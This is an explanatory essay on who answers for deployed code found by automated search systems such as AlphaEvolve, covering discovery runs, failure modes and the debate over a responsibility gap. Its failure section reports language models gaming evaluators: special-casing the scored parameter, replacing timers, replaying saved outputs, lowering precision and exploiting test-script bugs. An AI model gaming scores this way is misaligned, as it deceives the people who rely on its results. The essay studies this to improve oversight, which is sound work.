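# Accountability for deployed algorithms that no human designed

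## How code reaches production without a human designer

Automated algorithm discovery uses a search program to find new algorithms or improve old ones. The program generates many variants of some starting code, a script runs and scores each one, and the program builds the next round of variants from those that score well. Computer scientists have worked on versions of this method since the 1980s. Language models can now write the variants, which has made the method practical for larger pieces of commercial software. Since about 2024, companies have used the results in data centres, databases and warehouses.

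Most software has a human author, so if a scheduling routine brings down a service, an investigator can usually learn why it works as it does from the engineer who wrote it or from that engineer's notes. Code found by automated search also involves many people, but none of them thought of the idea that makes it work. Who should answer for its failures depends on what those people decided.

### What counts as a discovered algorithm

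A discovered algorithm is code whose working idea came from an automated search rather than a person, even if people chose the problem and approved the result. Who typed the code does not matter. When a developer asks a coding assistant for a cache that discards the least recently used item, the assistant writes the code, but the idea is hers or a textbook's, and she can check the code against her request. In a search, she specifies only the goal, such as fewer cache misses, and the search produces the method.

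A trained neural network also comes out of an automated process that raises a score, but the result is a very large set of numbers from which nobody can easily read a rule. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) lists opaque behaviour, running costs and safety concerns among the reasons operators keep neural networks out of many computer systems. A discovered algorithm is ordinary source code that an engineer can read, test and edit. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), Google chose a code search for its data-centre scheduler over deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, because code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

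Some programs are partly designed by people and partly discovered by a search. The software company JetBrains used a search to speed up the B-tree, a standard data structure that underlies the index in its programming tools. According to JetBrains' *How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (2026), the search mostly produced improved B-trees with optimisations for edge cases. People invented the B-tree decades ago, so only the optimisations were discovered. The term "discovered" seems to fit best for the part of a program that the search changed.

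### One discovery run, step by step

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a well-documented example of such a search system. A discovery run is one complete search, from the starting code to the code that people select.

A run begins with a seed program, which the search then modifies. In a Google tutorial, the task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The seed places the circles in concentric rings. Two comment lines mark the block that the search may rewrite. Everything outside that block stays fixed, including the code that checks for overlaps and computes the score.

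The system then sends a language model a prompt containing one earlier program to improve, several other good programs with their scores, and instructions that the user can extend with equations, papers or advice. The model returns an edit, usually a few lines to find and the lines to replace them with. In the 2025 version, a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote many edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. Applying each edit produces a candidate, meaning any program that the search generates and scores.

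Each candidate goes to the evaluator, the script that compiles, tests and scores it. Novikov and colleagues write the evaluator as a function *h* that maps a program to one or more numbers, which the search is designed to maximize. If two circles overlap, the tutorial's evaluator returns minus infinity and a note on what went wrong, which is added to later prompts. When evaluation takes a lot of computation, the user can set up a cascade, in which a candidate reaches the slow tests only after passing the quick ones. In practice the evaluator defines what counts as "better", because nothing it leaves out influences the search.

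The scored candidates go into an archive. AlphaEvolve's archive keeps some variety as well as the current leaders, because a search that builds only on the best program tends to get stuck. In the commercial version, each entry also records its parent, so a user can trace the lineage, the chain of ancestors from the seed to the selected code. In one of the matrix multiplication problems that Novikov and colleagues describe, fifteen successive changes went into the final program. When they gave the model the same seed every time, so that changes could not accumulate, the search did worse on both of their test problems. A discovered algorithm is therefore usually the result of many edits, each kept because of a score.

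*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) documents a run from start to finish, and shows most clearly what happens after the search ends. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, but much more slowly. The team, mostly at Google, started the search from an already well-optimised routine in an open-source library. Their evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran each candidate, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. It then timed the correct candidates on Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. The search ran on 100 of these chips and, within 24 hours, cut the time for one key operation from 10 to 4 milliseconds.

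A human programmer then reviewed the best program and merged it into the library. The team wanted to automate that step with a tool that checks whether the new code always does the same as the old, but in May 2026 they still described this as an unsolved research problem. Their evaluator had compared outputs on samples, so the reviewer had to judge whether the code would also be correct on other inputs.

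### The decisions people still make

People make at least five decisions in a run. They choose the problem, the seed, the evaluator and the winner, and they decide whether to release the code. The table shows who made these decisions in two cases, one inside Google and one at a customer. Borg, in the first column, assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres.

| Decision | Borg scheduling at Google | Index speed at JetBrains |
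|---|---|---|
| Problem | Google framed scheduling as packing jobs with two needs, processor time and memory, into machines | JetBrains picked the B-tree under its index |
| Seed program | The scheduling rule then in use | JetBrains' existing, heavily tuned B-tree |
| Evaluator | A Google simulator that replayed past workloads | JetBrains' synthetic speed tests, with unit tests for correctness |
| Choice of winner | Google, after a test on recent workloads that the search had not seen | JetBrains, after trying five candidates in the full product |
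| Release | Google, to its entire fleet | JetBrains; more product tests still to come in May 2026 |

Google filled every role when it used AlphaEvolve itself, but selling the system to the public split the work between two parties. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced the general release on 9 July 2026. The tool provider, here Google, is the company that supplies the search system or the model behind it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the discovered algorithm into use. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the language models, the archive and the component that assembles prompts, while the customer designs and builds the evaluator. The customer also runs the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*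 states that "AlphaEvolve never runs your evaluator directly"; the service sends candidates to the customer and receives numbers back. Google therefore never needs to see the tests used to select the code.

Google does advise on those tests, but it gives conflicting advice on whether a partly correct program should earn any credit, a central choice that the customer has to make. The guide to the optimisation target recommends keeping correctness as a hard gate, so that a wrong program fails however fast it is. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program which passes four tests out of five scores 0.8 and the search can build on it. Both approaches are sensible, since the gate protects against programs that are fast because they are wrong, and partial credit gives the search a direction.

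Deciding what an evaluator should reward can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the search to valid solutions. Gorantala and colleagues also had to strengthen their tests after early attempts failed to cover every case. An evaluator is like a specification that its writers keep revising as they see what the search produces, and each revision is another human decision.

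A person need not make all five decisions. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes add-ons that let a coding assistant configure the run, monitor it and help put the result into the customer's code, starting from a prompt as short as a request to make a model faster. The workflow in Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* ends with the customer taking the best candidate and implementing it "directly into your system architecture", with no separate step for human review. Customers can add one, as JetBrains did, but the deployer decides whether anyone reads the code before release.

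The tool provider also makes choices that customers may not notice. Google picks a default language model when a customer does not name one. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* shows that this default changed three times between June and October 2026, so two runs with the same seed and evaluator could have used edits from different models.

### From sorting routines to data centres

The best-known early case is AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023. It built sorting routines one machine instruction at a time and was rewarded for code that was correct and fast. It found shorter routines for sorting three to five items. Engineers translated them into C++, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ standard library accepted them. The reported speed gain was up to 70% for very short lists and about 1.7% for very long ones. The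 routines were tiny, and success was exactly defined as putting the list in order.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, was a DeepMind system from the same year that also used a language model to write the variants. It handled only a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. AlphaEvolve works on hundreds of lines in any programming language, and thousands of samples can be enough. It also handles problems where success is a matter of degree, which include most of the commercial deployments.

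The Borg scheduling rule is the longest-running of them. It had been in production for more than a year as of May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A data centre wastes capacity when a machine runs out of memory while its processors still have room, or the other way round. Novikov and colleagues report that the discovered rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle in this way. Borg first determines which machines can run a job, and the discovered code only ranks them. A bad ranking could therefore waste capacity or slow things down, but it could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

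AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming generation of Google's TPU chips to remove unnecessary bits, and the company's chip designers checked the change. Standard software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so this is weak evidence that AlphaEvolve finds improvements that would otherwise be missed. The case matters more as a precedent, because nobody can patch a chip's circuits like software once the chip is made. A year later, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist Jeff Dean described a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. It is unclear whether he meant the same circuit.

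The 2026 announcement also covers Spanner, Google's distributed database. Databases of this type periodically merge and rewrite their stored files, a process called compaction, so they write more data to disk than users asked them to store. The ratio of the two amounts is called write amplification, and AlphaEvolve's improved compaction rules cut it by 20%.

Outside Google, the payments company Klarna ran a three-week search over the software that trains one of its largest models. The search went through nearly 6,000 candidates, and Klarna says that training throughput doubled and the model improved. Its engineers credited the search with rewrites that "no engineer would have tried", according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius. The search produced the training code, and Klarna uses the neural network trained by that code, so a fault could pass through two layers that no person designed. FM Logistic,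 a warehouse operator, reports routes 10.4% more efficient than its earlier optimised ones. PacBio, which makes DNA sequencing instruments, uses a Google error-correction model that AlphaEvolve helped improve, with 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes Meta's own system, which searches for faster low-level code on AI chips, and claims a throughput gain of over 60% for one advertising model.

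All of these figures come from the companies themselves. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, a trade-press report, notes that the July launch came with no independent benchmarks. JetBrains reported a 15–20% better score on the synthetic tests that the search was optimising for. In the full product, the best candidate cut indexing time for a sample project from 17.4 to 16.6 seconds, or about 4.6%. Google's launch post described the synthetic score as a 15–20% improvement in the product's performance, and InfoQ then reported it as faster code completion, which is a different feature. The deployments are real, and the Borg figure rests on measurements across the fleet after release, but the sizes of the gains deserve more caution.

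### Readable code that nobody can explain

One might expect code from a search over thousands of programs to be a tangle. Often it is short. The Borg rule takes up seven lines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is then

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the machine with the highest score gets the job, other objectives aside. Take a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, *m* drops to 0.125 and the score is −4.875. The rule picks the first machine even though the second has more room, since the second would lose half its free processors and be left with memory that later jobs might not be able to use.

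An engineer can work out in a few minutes what the rule does, but why it has this form is harder to explain. The two ratios penalise imbalance, which makes sense. But the first two terms favour emptier machines, while a textbook packing rule such as best fit would choose the fullest machine that still has room. It is also unclear why all four terms have equal weight. Novikov and colleagues justify the rule by its results: it beat the old one in the simulator, on unseen data and then in the fleet. These results are good evidence that the rule works on Google's workloads, but they give little guidance on when it would stop working.

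PolicySmith, a system built by Dwivedula and colleagues, generated 500 candidate cache rules and scored them on a recording of one machine's storage traffic. The winning rule, about twenty lines long, gives each stored object 20 points for every past use, subtracts its age divided by 300 and its size divided by 500, and takes off another 40 points if the object is not on the list of recent evictions. The rule clearly penalizes old and large objects, but nobody can say why the divisor for age is 300, except that a program containing that number did best on that recording. Dwivedula and colleagues write that the programmer in such a system becomes a supervisor of synthesis, "not the author of logic".

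The difference between this code and code written by people may be one of degree. Human engineers also fill their code with constants they found by trial and error, and they forget their reasons or leave the company. But an engineer who tuned a constant by hand can usually give some account of what it was for and what else she tried, and others can question her. The archive of a discovery run holds a much fuller list of what the search tried, and even short descriptions of each change, but the language model generated those descriptions along with the code, and no person vouches for them as reasons.

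People can also supply an explanation afterwards. The largest single gain in the encryption run came from deleting a step that converted numbers to an 8-bit format. Gorantala and colleagues worked out that the deletion was safe because the values always lie between 0 and 255, which the format already in use represents exactly. That justification is as good as any a designer could have given, and the reviewer can answer for it. But finding it took experts in both cryptography and chip design, and a rule like the cache example may have no such justification. The only explanation left is then that the code scored well, and the person who can best explain the score is whoever decided what to measure.

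### Accountability, liability and responsibility

Accountability, liability and responsibility are easy to confuse. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences, such as a regulator, court, customer or manager. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Moral responsibility means that someone can fairly be blamed for an outcome, normally because they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what might happen.

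Suppose a logistics company deploys a discovered routing rule and, in an unusual week, the rule sends so many vehicles down one aisle that a worker is hurt. The head of operations may have to explain to the safety regulator how the rule came to be in use (accountability), and the company or its insurer may have to compensate the worker (liability). Blame is a separate matter, and might fall on no one or on the engineer who left crowding out of the evaluator. One party can bear any of these without the others. For example, a company can owe compensation when no employee did anything wrong, and an engineer may have to account for a decision that turns out to have been reasonable.

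The lack of a designer affects liability least, because a court can order payment without anyone knowing why the code has the form it has, although it must still decide who counts as the manufacturer. Responsibility is harder to assign, because the people involved controlled the search but did not foresee its result. For accountability, the closest substitute for a designer's reasons is an account of the five decisions, which the deployer can give only if the people who made them are known and kept a record of what they chose.

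## How discovered code fails, and whose decision each failure traces to

A discovered algorithm can have any bug that ordinary software can have. The search adds other ways to fail because it keeps whatever code scores well, even if that code isn't good. People decided what to score, which data to use, and what to do with the winning code, so an investigator can usually trace these added failures to one of the five decisions in a run.

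Much of the evidence comes from kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs), because researchers can time them and check their output automatically. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) ran 65 small searches over 22 kernel tasks with three language models. In each round, the model proposed a new version of the current kernel, and the search kept it if it was faster and its output was correct. Gallego then tested the final kernels on a held-out setting for each task, which the search had never used. In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the settings used in the search. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the gain nearly disappeared on the held-out setting, or the kernel got slower or gave wrong answers, while the other 37 kept their gains. Gallego classed two of the 16 as harmless because the hardware was already at its limit on the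 held-out setting.

### The evaluator leaves out a requirement

Gallego asked for kernels that work across a range of settings, but in one cryptographic task a parameter *d* equalled 2 in every setting the evaluator scored. In the fourth round, Claude Opus 4.7 added a fast path for *d* = 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its explanation, and left the general path slow. The final kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the seed on the scored settings, but at only 90% of the seed's speed when *d* was 3. In another task, a kernel by Gemini 3.1 Pro ran 36.5 times as fast as the seed on the scored settings but gave wrong results on the held-out one because an untested branch contained a wrong constant.

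Gallego left these settings out on purpose to see what would happen. In a company, the omission would trace to whoever wrote the evaluator. Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve take the same view. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

A reviewer could have caught both kernels without understanding the cryptography. Comparing the written requirements with the list of tested settings shows that *d* never varied, and the special branch for *d* = 2 is visible in the code. A requirement that nobody wrote down is harder to catch. If no one at the warehouse had thought about crowding in the aisles, a reviewer would have had nothing to compare the tests with. The omission would still trace to the evaluator, but it is much less clear that the evaluator's author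 would have done anything wrong.

### A candidate exploits a flaw in the evaluator

Sometimes the evaluator does test for a requirement, but the test misses some violations. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, but the evaluator checked only a finite set of points. A candidate could then score well with a function that dipped below zero between those points.

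Generated kernels fail in the same way. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, reports a bug in the test script of KernelBench, a widely used benchmark. The script ran a correct reference program first, then gave the kernel under test the same block of memory for its output. The correct answers were still in that memory, so a kernel that computed only part of the output passed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) checked kernels submitted by AI agents for such exploits and rejected 589 of the kernels, or 14.5%. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was calculating at lower precision than the task required. Another 134 kernels replaced the timing functions to report shorter times, and 67 saved the correct output during the correctness check and replayed it during the timed run. Training runs and agents differ from an evolutionary search, but in all three an automatic score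 determines what counts as success. These exploits don't require an intention to cheat, and Gallego's models had no instruction to exploit anything.

Hidden tests catch many but not all of these kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used two language models to judge 453 fast kernels that had passed a hidden test suite. Both judges flagged six, four of which were real exploits. One judge also flagged eight kernels with incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the permitted error. Those eight seem more worrying for a deployer than the four exploits, because the code is wrong and still passed every test.

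When a score looks odd, people tend to blame the model first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of tests for coding agents that found 28 defects in the checking scripts. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. Most of the defects rejected good work, but one script accepted a program's own accuracy figure instead of recalculating it.

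These failures trace to the evaluator too, but it is less reasonable to expect its author to foresee every loophole. The person who chose the winner had the easier task of checking one program by some other method. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes such a check for a mathematical result. The search used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. A separate program then recomputed the final bound in exact fractions, and when it had to round a logarithm, it rounded in the direction that could not make the bound look better than it was. For a kernel, a reviewer who reads the code can see that it replaces a timer or fills in only half of its output. On Google Cloud, that reviewer has to work for the customer, because Google does not see the evaluator.

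### The test conditions differ from live ones

An evaluator can measure the right thing and have no loopholes but still use unrepresentative data. One of Gallego's tasks sorts numbers into buckets. The numbers were spread evenly in the scored data, but a few values were very common in the held-out data. The kernels by Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 8.36 and 6.87 times as fast as the seed on the even data, but only 1.18 and 1.02 times as fast on the uneven data, where many parallel threads had to queue for the same bucket. The code contained no suspicious branch, because its whole strategy suited evenly spread data. A reviewer would have had to compare the test data with real data to see the problem.

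*AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can reduce throughput in a scheduling problem closer to Google's, sharing out requests among the machines that run a language model. A rule tuned for steady traffic lost 40% of its throughput when traffic came in bursts, and a rule tuned for bursts lost 35% in steady periods. Tuning by hand would carry the same risk, but a search fits a rule more closely to the traffic it is tuned on.

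Testing a component on its own can mislead in a similar way. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) argues that tests of a single kernel cannot fully capture its correctness or speed inside the complete software, so it runs each kernel through the same calls that a live service would make. JetBrains also tested its five best candidates in the full product.

Whoever chose the test data or built the simulator is responsible for a mismatch. As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose a system that repeatedly records recent traffic, searches for a better rule by replaying that traffic in a simulator, and puts the new rule into service automatically. They report that it performs 34% better on average than existing systems. No person chooses the winning rule or approves its release, so a failure would trace to whoever decided to let the system update itself, and to the limits, if any, that they set.

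### The winning score is partly luck

A search that picks the highest of many scores also tends to pick a lucky one. Suppose that *K* candidates are all equally good, and that each measured score equals the true quality plus an independent random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best score overstates the true quality on average by

overstatement = σ × κ(*K*)

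where κ(*K*) is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 3.7 for 6,000.

Klarna's search was about that size. If its timings had a standard error of 1%, the winner would have looked about 3.7% faster than the seed even if no candidate really was. Luck on that scale cannot explain a reported doubling of throughput, but it could explain a gain of 3 or 4%, which would be worth announcing for a large data centre.

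Real runs depart from this calculation in several ways. Candidates are not equally good, and the more they differ, the more likely it is that the winner won on merit. If true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation *s*, the overstatement becomes

overstatement = κ(*K*) × σ² / √(σ² + *s*²)

For 6,000 candidates this gives about 2.6σ when *s* equals σ, and only 1.2σ when *s* is three times σ.

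The errors are not independent either. All candidates usually face the same test cases, so easy cases raise every score and give no candidate an advantage. Many candidates are also near-copies of one another, so 6,000 candidates amount to far fewer than 6,000 independent draws. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the archives of 121 discovery runs, which contained 10,672 programs. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that the search added were identical to lines it had earlier deleted from the same lineage.

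Reusing the test cases creates a different problem. Running a candidate again averages out random variation in its timing, but a program that happens to suit the chosen cases will suit them every time, and its descendants may inherit the advantage. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in runs where language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The final score exceeded the accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 reused test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. They studied small models, and instructions rather than code, so the sizes may not carry over to a commercial code search. They also suggest that the effect may partly limit itself, because a lucky score is harder for the next version to beat.

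A held-out test corrects the reported score. Once the search has ended, someone runs the seed and the winner on cases that played no part in the selection. The winner's luck on the old cases gives it no advantage on the new ones, so the new error is as likely to be negative as positive. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The correction has limits:

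- It works fully only for a program that someone has already chosen. A team that runs five finalists on the held-out cases and picks the best brings back a bias of up to about 1.2 standard deviations.
- The cases must stay hidden. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally named the held-out setting, and some models wrote a special branch for it. The branches disappeared when he removed the information.
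- Fresh cases drawn from the same unrepresentative data as the old ones will confirm a gain that does not exist in live use.

Pelleriti and colleagues ran such a test on programming-contest problems, where the search had seen only the public test cases. They re-scored 30 runs on the contest's private cases, and in nine of them the private score had fallen while the public score had risen. On one problem, the winning program from one search system gained 1,606 rating points on the private cases, while the winner from another lost 1,610. Re-scoring cannot show whether such differences come from luck or from code that systematically fits the public cases, but a deployer would want to know about either.

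The decision at fault here is the decision to believe the winner's score. A reviewer needs little technical knowledge to question it. They can check the archive for the number of candidates and the evaluator for the number of test cases, and find out whether anyone ran the winner on fresh cases. Reading the winner's history may also be easier than it sounds, since the median lineage in the contest runs was only four steps from seed to final program.

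### The system around the code changes

Code can pass every sensible test at release and fail later because something else has changed. No well-documented case involves a discovered algorithm in live use, but one of Gallego's kernels shows how this can happen. Claude Opus 4.7 had rewritten a shared multiplication routine to use small lookup tables. In the scored mode, the compiler placed three copies of the routine in each thread's code, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the seed. In a second mode, it placed 15 copies, the chip ran out of its fastest storage, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the seed's speed. Both modes existed from the start in this experiment, but a company that used only the first and adopted the second a year later would have seen the same slowdown with no change to the discovered code.

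The deletion that sped up Gorantala and colleagues' encryption routine depends on a similar condition. If a later version of the library allowed values above 255, the output could be wrong.

Human-written code fails in this way too. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a fix that Microsoft shipped in July 2026 with a bug that locked up its servers only under a certain type of load. The bug was in production for more than three months before it contributed to an outage in November. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with it.

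A failure of this kind traces to whoever changed the surrounding system without rerunning the evaluator, or to the manager who assigned nobody to rerun it. The original reviewer could not have foreseen the change, but could have written down the conditions the code relies on. This is easy for the encryption routine, because an engineer can turn the limit of 255 into an automatic check. It would have been much harder for the multiplication routine, because the model's explanations never included the second mode in any of the ten rounds.

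### Outages reported so far

As of December 2026, no company seems to have publicly blamed a production failure on a discovered algorithm. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because few companies have said they run discovered code, and a bad rule in a scheduler like Borg would waste capacity without causing an outage outsiders would notice.

The nearest evidence concerns code that AI assistants wrote or changed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies, of whom 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The company behind the survey, Undo, sells debugging tools, and "linked to" is a broad term. Typically, an engineer asked for a particular change and an assistant wrote it. No evaluator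 chose the code from thousands of candidates, so we can learn something from these incidents about careless review and release, but almost nothing about the failures that come from selection.

Even the link to AI-written code is often weaker than it first appears. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the November 2026 outages at several US banks and the National Security Agency to botched security patches. AI models had found the flaws that the patches were meant to fix, and staff were installing too many patches to test them all. The large outage at Amazon's cloud division in October 2025 came from a timing fault in the automated management of internet addresses, and Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that the published cause was not AI-written code.

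Two other incidents at Amazon show how hard it is for outsiders to establish the cause of a failure. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relayed a *Financial Times* account of an outage in December 2025. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, a wrong setting for who may change what, and afterwards required a second person to review access to live systems. In March 2026 Amazon's shop went down for some customers, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 22,000 complaints. An internal document prepared for a meeting on recent outages at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting, according to Fortune, again citing the *Financial Times*. Amazon replied that none of the incidents it reviewed had involved AI-written code and only one had involved an AI tool. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed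 wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If that is right, the failure traces to the engineer and to whoever should have kept the wiki up to date, but only Amazon has the records to show it.

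## The argument that nobody is responsible, and the replies

The philosophical debate about such code is older than its commercial use. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can justly answer for what a learning machine does. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have known what the lifts would learn. The argument has roughly these steps:

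1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot predict what the machines will do, so they lack that control.
3. Nobody else had that control either. (Matthias does not state this step separately, but the conclusion needs it.)
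4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Matthias also discussed genetic programming, an older method, related to today's discovery runs, in which one program evolves others. He thought it left programmers with even less control than neural networks do, and that they could not check the evolved code for errors. People can now check most discovered algorithms. Google's chip designers checked the rewritten circuit, and a programmer reviewed the encryption routine before merging it.

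He objected to expert checking because a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist would be pointless if a pathologist had to confirm every diagnosis. But a discovered algorithm usually stops changing at release, so one review covers every later use. The self-updating scheduler that Jiang and colleagues propose is an exception, and is much more like the lifts.

Matthias also believed that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Few companies could make this argument for a discovered algorithm, since the search usually starts from code that already works. For example, Google could have kept its old scheduling rule, and JetBrains could have kept its old B-tree.

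### Control and foresight in a discovery run

Nobody in a discovery run controls what the search will produce, but people do decide what it is scored on and whether the result goes into use. Whether that control makes them responsible depends on how much they must foresee. In Gallego's cryptographic task, anyone could have predicted that a search scored only on *d* = 2 might neglect other values, even though nobody could have predicted that the model would add a fast path for that value.

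If responsibility required foreseeing the exact fault, programmers would hardly ever be responsible for their own bugs. It seems fairer to require foresight of the kind of fault. Someone who leaves a ladder against a wall overnight can be responsible for a fall without knowing who would fall. Someone who writes an evaluator often has enough foresight to meet that test, and gains more each time researchers publish another exploit.

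The reviewer can read the code, compare the tested settings with the requirements and reject the winning code. Review gives only partial foresight for some code, such as Dwivedula and colleagues' cache rule, because the reviewer can see what the rule does but not when it would stop working well.

The person who approves the release has the most direct control, because refusing takes no understanding of the algorithm. They need to know whether anyone tested the winning algorithm on new cases and how quickly the old version could be restored. Their manager decides how much time reviewers get and whether anyone reruns the evaluator when the surrounding system changes. The manager can foresee the effects of those decisions without knowing the code.

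This leaves the failures that none of these people could reasonably have expected. Such failures also occur in human designs, but they may be more common in discovered code, because experience with human designs is a poor guide to how rewrites as unusual as Klarna's will fail. Matthias's argument therefore seems right about some cases, though nobody knows how many.

### Four barriers to accountability

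Even when someone is responsible, it may be hard to find out who, or to get them to answer. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates them for machine learning.

Helen Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability "many hands", meaning that several teams, outside suppliers and hardware makers contribute to a system and none of them controls the whole. In a discovery run, investigators can use the archive to trace a fault to the edit that introduced it, so the number of edits is not much of an obstacle. The split between deployer and tool provider is a bigger one, since the customer's evaluator selected the code but Google's default model may have written it. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through such layers as a solvable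 technical problem. That seems right for discovered code if both parties keep their records.

Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable and therefore as nobody's fault. A deployer could say the same about loopholes in evaluators. But Cooper and colleagues point out that what counts as inevitable changes, because leaving an error in starts to look careless once a new tool can catch it. Re-scoring the winner on fresh cases usually takes little effort, so a company that skipped it has a poor excuse for believing an inflated score. The makers of a neural network can at least say that some rate of misclassification comes with the method, but a wrong constant in a kernel is a mistake.

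People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Of the four barriers, this one probably applies most strongly to discovered code, because "the search cheated" sounds like an explanation even though it leaves out who wrote the test that the search got around. Even the researchers who audited the tests for coding agents tended to blame the model first.

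The last barrier is ownership without liability, where companies claim strong property rights in software but refuse to pay for the harm it does. How far this protects a deployer or tool provider depends on contracts and liability law. Companies can also use property rights to withhold information. According to Cooper and colleagues, vendors cite trade secrets to turn away independent auditors, and a deployer could do the same to protect its evaluator and archive.

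### Kroll's reply: software has a purpose

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects the idea that software can be too obscure for anyone to answer for it. People build and deploy software for a purpose, and whoever deploys it has decided it is good enough for that purpose. They must have had reasons, which others can examine even if nobody understands how the software works. Calling such a system inscrutable is therefore a "category error", because it treats a human decision as a property of the technology.

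Kroll says we can understand a system through its goals, requirements and design decisions, or by measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. He calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice" by whoever controls the system. He compares the standard to medicine, where we expect a certain level of care from doctors even though they, too, cannot foresee every outcome.

This reply suits discovered code in one respect, because the evaluator is a runnable statement of what the deployer wanted. Kroll wants investigators to find out who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Investigators could learn much of this from a well-kept evaluator and archive. He also wants to know why a system works one way and not another, but for a number like the cache rule's divisor of 300, the only explanation is that it scored well.

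Kroll might not mind if nobody can explain how an algorithm works, since he puts careful validation above such explanations. He warns that explanations can become "just-so stories" that lend credibility to a wrong idea. His warning also applies to the descriptions that language models write of their own edits.

His most useful point against Matthias is that foreseeability depends on who is looking. Some failures seem unforeseeable because the people who tried to foresee them lacked the relevant knowledge. He suggests that activists or journalism scholars might have foreseen fake news on social media when programmers did not. In the hypothetical warehouse where a discovered routing rule crowded an aisle, the floor staff might have warned the evaluator's author about the crowding in a short conversation.

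But Kroll's argument establishes only that somebody judged the code fit for use, not who did. An organisation under pressure may hold the wrong person responsible.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a person close to an accident takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash.

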